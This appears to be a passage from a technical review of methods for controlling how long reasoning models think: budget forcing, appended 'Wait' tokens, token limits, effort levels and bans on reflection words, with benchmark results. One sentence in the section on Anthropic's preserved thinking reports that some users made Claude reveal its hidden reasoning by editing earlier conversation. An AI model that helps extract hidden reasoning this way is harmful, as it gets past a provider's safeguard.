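A limit of around 30,000 tokens, with no extension, raised accuracy slightly, from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH-500 and from 56.6% to 57.6% on GPQA Diamond, because a model stuck in a loop could still give its best guess.

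### Limits in serving software

NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)*, part of the documentation for the company's model-serving software, describes a limit similar to the s1 cap. A component that edits logits before each token is sampled counts the tokens in the trace. When the count reaches the budget, the component forces the end marker and then turns off so that the answer proceeds normally. If the model has not reached the end of a line, the limiter allows it to exceed the budget by up to 10% to finish the sentence. The operator can also have the software add "Final answer:" after the marker.

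For some models, NVIDIA offers a softer setting that encourages shorter reasoning without limiting its length. The company recommends the hard budget when reasoning must not exceed a set length. But the hard budget guarantees only that the marker appears. The early-stopping experiments on QwQ-32B showed that some models keep reasoning after an inserted marker, in the space meant for the answer.

When Qwen3's reasoning reaches the token limit, Alibaba's software adds a stop phrase to the trace, to the effect that time is limited and the model must now give its solution. The software then closes the trace and lets the model answer. The phrase presumably helps because an end marker is more likely to follow such a sentence than to follow a half-finished calculation.

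Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, measured how much accuracy a cap costs at different lengths. They cut Qwen3-14B's traces on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, and read off an answer at each cut:

| Reasoning tokens allowed | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4% |
| 512 | 60.0% |
| 2,048 | 70.8% |
| 8,192 | 76.6% |
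| No cap | 76.8% |

The highest cap did almost no harm because the median trace on these questions was only about 1,100 tokens. The same cap would interfere more on GPQA Diamond, where 18.7% of the model's traces were still unfinished at 8,192 tokens. A single limit for all questions therefore mostly affects the hard ones.

Longer reasoning does not always correct a wrong answer. Carlon and colleagues took reasoning traces that led to a wrong answer when cut short, and let the model continue at length. It then reached the right answer in 26.5% to 38.2% of cases, compared with 20.0% to 30.1% when it had to answer at once. In 35.8% to 55.8% of cases, it still gave the original wrong answer after the longer run.

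### Telling the model how much of its budget remains

Some methods give the model information about its token limit so that it can finish in time. When the prompt states the limit, the number chosen has little effect on the length of the reasoning. Carlon and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B limits from 512 to 16,384 tokens, along with a request to be concise. Across that range, the median trace on GPQA Diamond grew only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. Only 1.9% of traces stayed within the tightest limit, while 99.2% stayed within the loosest, which most would have met anyway. The prompt did shorten typical traces by 12% to 17% compared with no prompt, so it worked as a general request for brevity.

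The model's activations may help explain why. At the end of the prompt, a readout from the activations could identify the exact limit with a balanced accuracy above 0.9. Once reasoning began, the readout mostly did no better than chance, so the limit was usually no longer present in a form that the readout could detect.

One response is to remind the model repeatedly of its token limit. *THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (Pu, Saxon and colleagues, 2025) set a deadline for each question based on its predicted difficulty, then interrupted the trace every 250 tokens, or halfway to the deadline if that came sooner. Each time, it inserted a first-person note of how many tokens the model had used and how many were left. If the text already contained a final answer, the software stopped there. At the deadline, it added a note that time was up and restricted sampling so that only an answer could follow.

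Pu and colleagues tested whether the reminders mattered by comparing this method with a sudden cut, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The easy questions are the mathematics part of DUMB500, a set the team wrote to be trivial for people.

| Test | Unaltered | Sudden cut | Reminders, then cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy mathematics | 58% (3,570 tokens) | 37% (377) | 67% (447) |
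| MATH-500 | 47% (3,015) | 52% (1,938) | 48% (1,590) |
| Logic puzzles | 3% (3,861) | 22% (1,254) | 19% (1,368) |
| GPQA | 15% (2,815) | 20% (922) | 21% (1,279) |

On the easy questions, reminders raised accuracy by 30 points over the sudden cut while using only 70 more tokens. This advantage disappeared on the other tests. The sudden cut did slightly better on MATH-500 and the logic puzzles, and both methods scored below the 25% expected from random guessing on GPQA's four-option questions. Pu and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in ten attempts, on which reminders scored 87% and the sudden cut 82% on MATH-500. They also report that their method lowered accuracy from 0.94 to 0.80 on the full-sized QwQ-32B, so saving tokens can make a strong model much less accurate.

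Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *BudgetThinker*, trained models to respond to reminders about their token budget. They added eight special tokens to the vocabulary, and during decoding the software inserts one after each eighth of the budget. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, a reminder appears every 500 tokens. Because the reminders mark fractions of the budget, the same eight work for a budget of any size. The prompt also states the limit.

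Training began with 41,000 worked solutions containing the signals, and continued with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, a proper format and a suitable length. For a response of length $|y|$ and a budget $B$, the length reward was:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \max\left(1 - \gamma\left(\frac{B-|y|}{B}\right)^2,\ 0\right)$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ is 1 for a response within the budget and 16 for one over it. A response that overshoots by a quarter scores 0, while one that undershoots by a quarter still scores 0.94. A response that uses half its budget scores 0.75 and one that uses all of it scores 1, so the formula also slightly rewards the model for using more of its budget, which suits a deadline better than an operator who pays per token.

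On MATH-500, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model finished within a budget of 2,000 tokens on 79.8% of problems and within 4,000 on 95.4%. Across the budgets tested, its average accuracy on MATH-500 and a second competition set was 4.2% higher than the original model's, though on the harder AIME 2024 the two models scored about the same. Wen and colleagues also found that signals at each eighth of the budget worked better than no signals or signals every 250 tokens, and that signals every 250 tokens worked better than signals every 50. The signals made cutoffs rarer, but the software still cut off any trace that reached the limit and allowed 50 more tokens for an answer.

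### What customers can set

Customers of the large commercial providers have fewer of these controls. Anthropic's documentation from the second half of 2026 is a detailed example, covering both the settings and the treatment of the trace.

The main setting for Claude models is a named level. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels, from "low" to "max", and describes the setting as a behavioural signal, not a strict token budget. At lower levels, Claude still reasons about hard problems, but for less time. Anthropic advises starting at "high" for Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model, because that level already provides most of the gain and "max" often adds little.

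Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the server writes the chosen effort level into the prompt. Effort therefore seems to work as an instruction that the model has learned to follow, not as a change to logits in the decoding software. It resembles the s1 prompts for short or long thinking, but with training to make the model respond more reliably. Customers can also add ordinary sentences such as "Answer directly without deliberating", although Anthropic warns that the effect can depend on the exact wording.

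AI providers are moving away from numeric budgets. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes an older mode in which the customer sets a number of reasoning tokens for each request. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and every model from the Claude 5 generation onwards reject such requests with an error. Other providers have also favoured named effort levels. OpenAI has offered them since o1, and Google switched to them in 2025 with Gemini 3, after using a numeric thinking budget in Gemini 2.5.

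Agents, which are models that work through long tasks by calling software tools, can also be given a token limit. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown, visible only to the model, of the tokens left for the whole task, including reasoning, tool calls, their results and the final text. In its example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens spends 5,000 on reasoning and a first tool call, then sees about 95,000 remaining. The idea is similar to BudgetThinker's but on a much larger scale, with a minimum budget of 20,000 tokens. Anthropic notes that the model may exceed the budget, and that if the budget is far too small for the task, the model may refuse it or stop early with a partial result.

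| Setting | What the customer chooses | Does the provider enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | A level from "low" to "max" | No, the model treats it as guidance |
| Task budget | Tokens for a whole agent task, at least 20,000 | No, the model sees a countdown |
| Output limit | Tokens for reasoning and answer together | Yes, by cutting the text off |

Only the output limit is strictly enforced, but it is a worse tool than budget forcing, which ends the reasoning and leaves room for an answer. If the model reaches the output limit while still reasoning, the customer pays for the tokens and gets no answer, so Anthropic tells customers to set the limit high enough for both the reasoning and the answer.

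Customers cannot get around this by adding "Wait" or an end marker to Claude's trace, because the interface never returns the raw reasoning. It returns a block containing an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, along with either a summary written by a different model or no readable text at all. To continue a conversation, the customer sends the block back, and the server decrypts the copy to restore the original. If the readable part was blank, the server ignores anything the customer has typed into it. *Thinking encryption*, from AWS, the Amazon cloud service that also sells access to Claude, adds that the encrypted field is used to verify that Claude generated the block.

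In the second half of 2026, Anthropic extended this protection to the text around the trace. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the server now returns an error if the system prompt, tools or messages that preceded a block have changed. Developers can choose to have the affected blocks dropped instead. The rule applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since August 31, 2026 on four slightly older models. It is meant to prevent distillation, which is training another model on Claude's output. Some users had found a way to make Claude print its hidden reasoning by editing the earlier conversation. As a side effect, the rule also keeps customers from controlling the length of the trace token by token.

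### Stopping sooner or reasoning better

A setting that shortens traces with little loss of accuracy may make the reasoning more efficient, or it may simply make the model stop sooner. Comparing finished traces cannot show which happened. Carlon and colleagues therefore compared pairs of runs on the same question after the same number of reasoning tokens, which they call a matched horizon. If a run was still going at that point, they closed the trace and took the answer option with the highest logit. If it had already finished, they scored the finished result.

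At a horizon of $B$ tokens, the accuracy difference between two settings is a weighted sum over four groups of pairs:

$$\Delta(B) = \sum_{s=1}^{4} \pi_s\, d_s$$

Each pair belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether neither run has finished, only the first has, only the second has, or both have. The weight $\pi_s$ is a group's share of all pairs, and $d_s$ is the accuracy difference within it. If a setting improves the reasoning itself, the difference should appear in pairs where both runs are unfinished, whereas if it only makes the model stop sooner, the difference should come from pairs where only one run has finished. The separation is imperfect because a setting that makes the model finish easy questions early also changes which questions remain in the unfinished group.

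By this test, stating a token limit in the prompt did little for Qwen3-14B's reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, the accuracy difference at matched horizons ranged from −0.5 to +1.3 points. On MMLU-Pro, it was +2.0 points at 512 tokens and close to zero at longer horizons. Stating the actual cutoff was no better than stating a different number.

A plainer instruction, to reason concisely and give priority to an early usable answer, did more. At 512 tokens it raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59.7% to 63.5% and reduced the median trace from 1,083 tokens to 679. Part of the gain came from finishing sooner, as the share of runs that had already finished with a correct answer rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. The unfinished reasoning also improved. When the researchers read every answer under the same ordinary prompt, the overall gain was 3.1 points. Among pairs with both runs unfinished, it was 2.7 points, with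 a wide interval of 0.6 to 5.0. Those pairs made up about 62% of the total, so they contributed roughly half the overall gain. At 2,048 tokens, the overall gain was smaller, at one point, and uncertain.

Effort levels gave a different result in tests of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, open models from OpenAI with low, medium and high settings. The researchers cut each high-effort run at the length where the low- or medium-effort run on the same question had stopped. The lower-effort answers were more accurate by 14.5 to 26.3 points. This gap may overstate the gain in efficiency, because the comparison favours the lower setting by design. The lower-effort run has finished, while the high-effort run is cut off partway through.

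Comparing the settings at a fixed 512 tokens is fairer. At that length, the lower-effort settings led by 2.8 to 19.0 points, and the largest contribution in every comparison came from pairs in which the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run had not. Pairs in which neither run had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points, and the difference within that group was never clearly above or below zero. Lower effort mostly made these models commit to an answer sooner, with little sign that it made each token of reasoning more useful. High effort could still be more accurate when allowed to finish.

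For an operator with a tight deadline, low effort is therefore a better choice than cutting high effort short, but the model's confidence then matches its accuracy less well. In 20.9% to 36.0% of the finished lower-effort answers, the model gave the correct option a probability below one in ten thousand, compared with 0.2% to 11.7% of the interrupted high-effort ones. When a finished run settles on a wrong answer, the model usually gives that answer a very high probability, while an interrupted run leaves some probability for the alternatives. This makes confidence less useful for deciding which lower-effort answers to check.

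These results cover two families of open models on multiple-choice questions, with smaller tests on open-ended mathematics. Only Anthropic can use this method to test whether effort works the same way in Claude, because the method requires cutting the raw trace at a chosen token and forcing an answer.

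## What appending "Wait" does in other models

When Muennighoff and colleagues appended "Wait", their model solved two more AIME problems out of 30. In later experiments on other models, inserting "Wait" a few times could raise accuracy on easy problems but did little for hard ones, and inserting it many times usually lowered accuracy. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models, because appending a word requires access to the raw trace.

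Suppose a model answers a share $a$ of problems correctly without "Wait". If the word makes it correct a share $r$ of its wrong answers and abandon a share $b$ of its right ones, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,b$$

A model that starts at 80% accuracy has four right answers for every wrong one, so its accuracy rises only if it corrects wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it abandons right ones.

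### Accuracy rises, then falls

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. They controlled trace length in two ways. In the first, they used budget forcing to append "Wait" a chosen number of times, with trace length limited only by the model's maximum of about 32,000 tokens. In the second, they set an exact length for every trace, between 256 and 16,384 tokens, appending "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop early and ending the trace when it reached the target.

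With the first method, accuracy rose and then fell. The smallest model's results on GSM8K were:

| Average reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 385 (no "Wait" appended) | 82.2% |
| 1,100 | 87.3% |
| 15,980 | 70.3% |

With the second method, accuracy consistently declined as the required length grew. A fixed length is especially unsuitable for easy questions, because the model must generate as many tokens for them as for hard ones.

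### Is the early gain an illusion?

Ghosal and colleagues argue that even the initial rise is a "mirage". In their view, "Wait" does not improve the reasoning but only makes the model's answers more varied, and some of the extra variety happens to land on the right answer. They illustrate this with a simple model in which answers are points on a line. The language model's answers follow a normal distribution, and the reward is a bell curve whose centre lies a distance $d$ from the average answer. If $s^2$ is the sum of the two curves' variances, the expected reward is

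$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{e^{-d^2/(2s^2)}}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

If the typical answer is far from the target, a wider spread puts more answers near the target, until the spread is so wide that most answers miss. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the expected reward peaks when $s = d$. For example, if the two centres are 3 apart and the reward curve has a variance of 1, the expected reward is 0.030 when the answers have a variance of 1, peaks at 0.081 when it is 8, and falls to 0.038 when it is 99. The typical answer is equally far from the target in all three cases. If the typical answer is already on target, any extra spread lowers the reward.

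The team checked this on a real model by sampling several answers after each "Wait" and measuring their entropy, which is higher when the answers vary more. On MATH-500, the smallest model's entropy rose from 0.02 to 0.12 as the average trace grew from 2,657 tokens to 4,983, and accuracy rose by 1.5 points. At 16,109 tokens, entropy had reached 3.0 and accuracy had fallen to 78.3%, compared with 83.2% without "Wait".

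This evidence fits the explanation but does not establish it, because entropy and accuracy could both change for some other reason. Variety alone also does not easily explain the early gain on GSM8K. The model already solved 82% of those problems, so more variety should have lowered accuracy on most of them from the start. A simpler explanation for the net gain of five points is that the model genuinely corrected careless errors.

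The entropy figures are also difficult to interpret. Even if the unit is bits, a model that is right 78% of the time could have an entropy of 3.0 only if its wrong answers were spread over more than a thousand values per problem. The measure therefore probably counts different wordings of the same answer as separate answers. The decline at great length is well supported, but the claim that the early gain is an illusion is not.

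### How a model loses a right answer

*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on distilled models of up to 14 billion parameters. When a model finished before using its 32,000-token budget, the software cut the response where the model had begun to conclude, appended "Wait" and let it continue, up to 20 times. Accuracy was averaged over 128 responses per problem, so chance affects these results much less than those of the s1 experiment. The table shows accuracy without and with forced continuations. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

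| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 29.3% → 24.6% | 23.6% → 19.9% | 33.9% → 33.4% | 19.2% → 17.7% |
| 7B | 54.4% → 50.1% | 40.5% → 35.1% | 50.7% → 47.8% | 37.9% → 36.6% |
| 14B | 68.9% → 70.2% | 52.8% → 52.6% | 55.6% → 56.8% | 51.5% → 51.9% |

The two smaller models lost accuracy on all four tests. The largest gained accuracy on three of them, by at most 1.3 points. On AIME 2024, further rounds of forcing lengthened the smallest model's average trace from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000, while its accuracy fell steadily.

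On one geometry problem, for example, the smallest model reached the correct answer, 113, in 9,287 tokens. After the first two forced continuations, it checked the calculation and gave 113 again. After the third, it tried another approach, found that its new figures conflicted with an approximate value from a coordinate calculation, and settled on 15. Aghajohari and colleagues conclude that a model that already checks its own work second-guesses itself when given the extra prompt, and often discards useful work.

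Longer reasoning did help when the software let the model decide when to stop. Delethink, the researchers' own method, has the model reason in chunks. At the end of each chunk, the software deletes most of the earlier reasoning, and the model continues from the question and the last few thousand tokens. The model can still stop at any point. Without special training, the 7B model scored 64.1% on AIME 2024 with Delethink, compared with 54.4% normally and 50.1% with forced continuations. More reasoning seems to be useful while the model is still working on a problem, but appending "Wait" adds it only afterwards.

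### Models trained under a token limit

A model's training can also determine whether it benefits from more tokens. Developers often cap response length during reinforcement learning to save computation. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of this cap, then tested budget forcing both to lengthen and to shorten reasoning.

They trained one version of Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba reasoning model, on competition mathematics with a cap of about 4,000 tokens, and another with a cap of about 8,000. A response that reached the cap without an answer earned no reward. The original model rarely finishes so quickly. When allowed 64,000 tokens, it used an average of 27,320 on AIME problems. The researchers then measured accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 under different limits:

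| Token limit in the test | Original model | Trained with 4,000 cap | Trained with 8,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1.1% | 35.9% | 24.3% |
| 8,000 | 7.8% | 44.3% | 50.2% |
| 16,000 | 38.9% | 47.6% | 53.7% |
| 32,000 | 65.6% | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| 64,000 | 78.3% | 48.2% | 53.7% |

The version trained under the 4,000-token cap scored 34.8 points higher than the original at that limit but 30.2 points lower at 64,000 tokens, where it used an average of only 4,970. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this budget internalization, because the training limit still affects the model's behaviour after training. The AIME result held across three training runs at each cap, and small models from Google and NVIDIA showed the same pattern.

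The original model's low score at 4,000 tokens could mean that it had not yet found the answer, or that it had found it but kept reasoning. To distinguish these, the team used budget forcing to make the model answer at the limit. Compared with ordinary decoding under the same total limit, accuracy rose from 0.6% to 9.4% on AIME, from 4.0% to 60.3% on GPQA Diamond, and from 5.3% to 19.8% on LiveCodeBench.

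Guessing explains part of the GPQA gain, since an unfinished response scores zero while random guessing scores 25%. But 60% is far above chance, so the original model had often reasoned enough to answer correctly and had not stopped. On AIME, it usually had not reasoned enough. The version trained under the 4,000-token cap scored 35.9% at the same limit, so it had learned to reach answers in fewer tokens as well as when to stop.

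The second experiment forced that trained version to continue. The software removed its end marker and final answer, appended "Wait" and let it carry on, up to four times:

| Test | Change from "Wait" at the 64,000-token limit | Original model's lead before "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.0 points | 30.2 points |
| GPQA Diamond | +2.7 points | 9.1 points |
| LiveCodeBench | +5.0 points | 9.0 points |

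On AIME, appending "Wait" recovered none of the accuracy that the original model gained from long reasoning. At a limit of 4,000 tokens, it lowered accuracy by 36.1 points on AIME and 51.0 on GPQA, presumably because the extra checking left no room for an answer. In one example at a larger limit, the model had already found the correct answer, 25. After "Wait", it checked the answer again and wrote "Actually I already did this twice and it's correct."

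Zavidnyi and colleagues infer that the cap compressed the model's reasoning rather than only teaching it to stop early. The experiment does not quite settle this. On AIME, up to four insertions of "Wait" added an average of only 2,580 tokens, for a total of roughly 7,500, far below the original model's 27,320. Because "Wait" did not bring back long reasoning, the result does not show whether long reasoning would have helped. On LiveCodeBench, the added tokens recovered more than half of the gap. Unlike the main AIME comparison, the tests on the other two sets used models from a single training run.

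### What the training cap had changed

Before training, 79% of the model's responses to the training problems were still unfinished at 8,000 tokens, so long attempts mostly earned nothing even if the reasoning was sound. Training made such attempts less likely and reinforced the few that reached a correct answer in time. To find out which part of this process mattered, the team changed one element of the 8,000-token training at a time. They also fine-tuned the original model directly on two sets of its own correct solutions. The figures compare each result with the original model on AIME:

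| Training | At 8,000 tokens | At 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +41.3 points | −22.3 points |
| Easier problems (GSM8K) | +11.6 | −6.8 |
| No division by response length | +39.3 | −23.1 |
| Cut-off responses ignored | +29.2 | −19.1 |
| Extra penalty near the cap | +35.0 | −28.8 |
| Forced answers for cut-off responses | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| Strong penalty for departing from the original model | +23.2 | −8.6 |
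| Fine-tuning on naturally short traces | −1.4 | +4.3 |
| Fine-tuning on traces cut at 4,000 tokens | +9.3 | −38.4 |

The treatment of unfinished responses made a large difference, while the division by response length that Liu and colleagues criticised in GRPO made almost none. When the software forced an answer from each unfinished response and scored it, the model kept nearly all its accuracy at 64,000 tokens but did not improve at 8,000. No version achieved the full gain at short lengths while keeping the original model's accuracy at long ones.

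The two fine-tuning runs show that the effect does not require reinforcement learning. Both used correct solutions of up to about 4,000 tokens. In one set, the model had finished reasoning on its own. In the other, the software had cut off longer reasoning and forced an answer. Only training on the interrupted traces hurt performance at long lengths, which suggests that the model had learned to answer from unfinished reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because the interrupted traces probably came from harder problems.

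Losing the ability to use more tokens lowers scores only slightly on tests that don't require them. On GPQA, at the largest limit, the version trained under the 8,000-token cap scored only 2.2 points below the original, and its average response was 4,560 tokens, down from 11,150. That would often be a good trade for an operator who pays for each token.

### Other words and a trained token

Other words have had similarly mixed results. In *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, a blog post for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul examined budget forcing across model families, in models without reasoning training and with words other than "Wait". They report that it helped in some cases but not in others.

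Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, asked whether a trained token could work better than an ordinary word. They added a new token to the vocabulary of three distilled models. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the new token's embedding began as a copy of the one for "Wait". They then adjusted only those numbers, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in the required format.

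The researchers compared the trained token with ordinary words and with the instruction "Critique your previous step and try again". The software overrode the end marker up to three times, with a limit of 9,216 reasoning tokens. They used a corrected edition of the GSM8K test.

| Appended text | GSM8K, 1.5B | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 8B | AIME 2024, 1.5B | AIME 2024, 7B | AIME 2024, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
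| No override | 78.1% | 88.8% | 78.4% | 23.9% | 46.1% | 35.7% |
| "Alternatively" | 78.8% | 89.3% | 79.8% | 23.5% | 46.5% | 36.9% |
| "Hmm" | 79.5% | 91.2% | 85.2% | 24.5% | 47.2% | 38.2% |
| "Wait" | 80.1% | 91.7% | 84.9% | 23.9% | 47.2% | 38.4% |
| Instruction to critique | 76.1% | 88.9% | 77.8% | 23.1% | 46.4% | 35.7% |
| Trained token | 83.7% | 94.9% | 93.8% | 24.1% | 46.8% | 41.3% |

"Wait" and "Hmm" performed about equally well, and both beat "Alternatively" on GSM8K. The explicit instruction had almost no effect or slightly hurt performance, even though it is much clearer. A likely reason is that the models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, where "Wait" often precedes a re-check and a formal instruction rarely does.

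The trained token clearly beat "Wait" on GSM8K, but on AIME 2024 it did so only in the 8B model, and it brought no clear gain on AIME 2025. AIME traces are long, so many probably reached the token limit before the model produced an end marker to override.

Part of the apparent benefit came from better formatting. An automatic checker that accepted only answers in the expected form gave the 1.5B model 66.0% on GSM8K without forcing, 62.9% with "Wait" and 80.9% with the trained token. When a second language model also judged the answers that the checker could not read, the scores were 78.1%, 80.1% and 83.7%. The trained token's advantage over no forcing shrank from 14.8 points to 5.6, and "Wait" now raised the score instead of lowering it. Small gains from budget forcing are therefore hard to interpret unless the scoring method is known.

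Appending "Wait" can also make results worse outside mathematics. In machine translation tests, inserting a single "wait" after a model's natural stopping point consistently made the translation worse. Extra reasoning worked better when the model was editing a draft translation, perhaps because a draft contains specific errors to find.

### How forced reasoning turns into repetition

Muennighoff and colleagues found that too many overrides could trap their model in a loop. Reasoning models also loop without forcing or an attack. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 responses to each AIME problem from 2024 and 2025 at several temperatures. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same run of 30 words or word pieces at least 20 times.

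At low temperatures, the 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of responses and the 32B version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on QwQ-32B's traces, looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B itself looped in 4%. A model that had learned perfectly from its teacher would loop no more than the teacher does, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to imperfect learning. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on harder problems, in 51% of attempts at the hardest and 13% at the easiest.

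They describe two ways in which imperfect learning can cause loops. The first arises when the useful next step is hard to identify but repeating something is easy. Suppose that at some point in the training data, the text restates an earlier fact with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the one useful step. If the model cannot tell which of $n$ possible steps is the useful one, training leads it to give each of them a probability of

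$$\frac{1-p}{n}$$

If the probability of restating the fact is $p = 0.3$ and there are $n = 5$ possible steps, each step has a probability of only 0.14. Greedy decoding then restates the fact every time, although the useful step came next in 70% of the training data. Small models trained on an artificial path-finding task with these proportions looped heavily at low temperatures.

Loops can also arise when several steps are about equally good. A small learning error biases the model towards one of them, and it tends to make the same choice whenever it returns to a similar point. In one trace, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times. Each repeated passage then makes another repetition more likely.

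Pipis and colleagues did not test appended words, but the first mechanism may explain why forcing can lead to loops. Once a model has settled on an answer, stopping is often the most useful next step, but the override prevents it. Restating the answer is among the easiest ways to continue, and each restatement makes another more likely. Raising the temperature only partly solves the problem. At high temperatures, the small OpenThinker3 models rarely looped but still wrote much longer responses than QwQ-32B.

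*Thinking Long, but Short* (Metel, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes another approach, Min-Seek, which changes how the model reads its earlier reasoning. A language model normally stores an internal record of each earlier token, called a key, together with the token's position in the text. Min-Seek stores the keys without positions and gives them new consecutive positions before each new stretch of reasoning. The position numbers therefore need not keep growing, so the model can reason beyond its normal maximum length. Presumably, the model reads only part of its earlier reasoning at a time, as in Delethink.

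Metel and colleagues compared Min-Seek with budget forcing on five reasoning tasks, using the 1.5B and 7B models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They report that Min-Seek significantly improved accuracy and kept it stable over a wide range of forced continuations. This suggests that the decline under budget forcing comes partly from the growing text the model has to read, as well as from the repeated prompts to re-check.

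### When appending "Wait" helps

"Wait" helps most when a model makes careless errors in short traces and can detect them on a second pass. In one GSM8K example from Ringel and colleagues, the smallest model calculated that a farmer earned $7,938 a week from eggs. After the trained token, it wrote "no, let me try that again" and reached the correct figure of $294. With the token, about 7% of answers across the whole test changed from wrong to right and about 2% from right to wrong. The model's initial accuracy was 78%, so it corrected roughly a third of its wrong answers and changed fewer than 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. On AIME 2024, 9% of answers changed in each direction, although some of these changes may reflect ordinary variation between runs.

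For "Wait" to help, the model must also have stopped too soon, with tokens left under its limit. The word did little for the model trained to keep its reasoning short. Even where it helps, one to three insertions are safer than dozens. An operator can quickly check whether "Wait" helps by trying it on a sample of problems with known answers. Ringel and colleagues recommend doing this before training a special token, because their token brought little benefit where ordinary words had failed.

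Even where appending "Wait" raises accuracy, an operator may gain more by using the same number of tokens to generate several separate traces. Ghosal and colleagues compared "Wait" with a majority vote among independent traces. On GSM8K, 16,000 tokens are enough for about 40 traces of the smallest model's usual length. With that many tokens, voting raised accuracy by 10.1 points, while extending a single trace lowered it by 11.8. Voting works best when answers are short enough to compare, as in mathematics.

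*The Sequential Edge* found the opposite in a broader comparison of five open models on three tests. Given the same number of tokens, reasoning that explicitly built on previous attempts beat parallel voting in 95.6% of configurations. Both findings can be true if a model gains more from revising a complete earlier attempt than from a bare "Wait" at the end of its reasoning.

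## What happens when reflection words are banned

An operator who finds that appending "Wait" does not help can ban the word instead. If most re-checks only confirm an answer the model already has, a ban should save tokens with little loss of accuracy. In one experiment, a reasoning model kept its accuracy with 31% fewer tokens, but in another, accuracy fell significantly. Much of this difference comes from which words were banned. Banning "Wait" alone does little harm on most tests, but longer lists also remove words that models need for ordinary reasoning.

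### The NoWait procedure

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, designed a ban called NoWait. It works in four steps:

1. Run QwQ-32B 32 times on the AIME 2025 problems, split the traces at blank lines and collect the most frequent words that signal reflection.
2. Search the target model's vocabulary for every token that contains one of these keywords, which catches variants such as "Wait" and "WAIT".
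3. Remove accidental matches by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".
4. During decoding, set the logits of all the remaining matches to a large negative number, so that the model almost never samples them.

The published list has 17 keywords. Some usually signal a re-check ("wait", "hmm", "verify", "check", "double-check" and "again") or a change of approach ("alternative", "alternatively", "other" and "another"). The rest are the exclamations "ah" and "oh" and the common words "maybe", "however", "but", "now" and "any", several of which occur in all kinds of sentences. NoWait therefore tests the loss of many ordinary words, and its results are weak evidence about "Wait" in particular. The search in step 2 could also ban words that contain a keyword, such as "many", which contains "any", and "know", which contains "now". One of the published traces includes "know", so the manual filter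 presumably exempted that word.

### Results by model

The researchers ran each test five times with a limit of 32,768 tokens and marked any trace that reached the limit as wrong. AMC 2023 is an easier competition than AIME. The last four rows show models that reason about images or video.

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AMC 2023 | 91.3% → 95.5% | −30% |
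| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.3% → 71.3% | −16% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.67% → 68.00% | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3% → 62.7% | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% → 64.4% | −14% |
| Qwen3-32B | GPQA Diamond | 69.2% → 63.1% | −15% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | MMMU-Pro | 61.3% → 58.7% | −51% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | EMMA-mini | 34.75% → 27.50% | −60% |
| QvQ-72B-Preview | EMMA-mini | 32.0% → 28.0% | −26% |
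| QvQ-72B-Preview | MMVU (video) | 64.1% → 62.2% | −27% |

On mathematics, these models used many fewer tokens with no clear loss of accuracy. QwQ-32B's gain on AIME 2025 was only two more correct answers in 150 attempts, which is evidence that the ban did no harm there, but not that it helped. Skipping the reasoning did far more harm than the ban. When the team opened QwQ-32B's trace with a statement that it had finished thinking, its accuracy on AIME 2025 dropped to 40%.

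The results are worse outside mathematics. Kimi-VL lost accuracy on all four image tests. Its number of correct answers fell by about a fifth on EMMA-mini, which requires reasoning about text and pictures together. Qwen3-32B also lost six points on the text-only science questions of GPQA Diamond.

### Re-checking in other words

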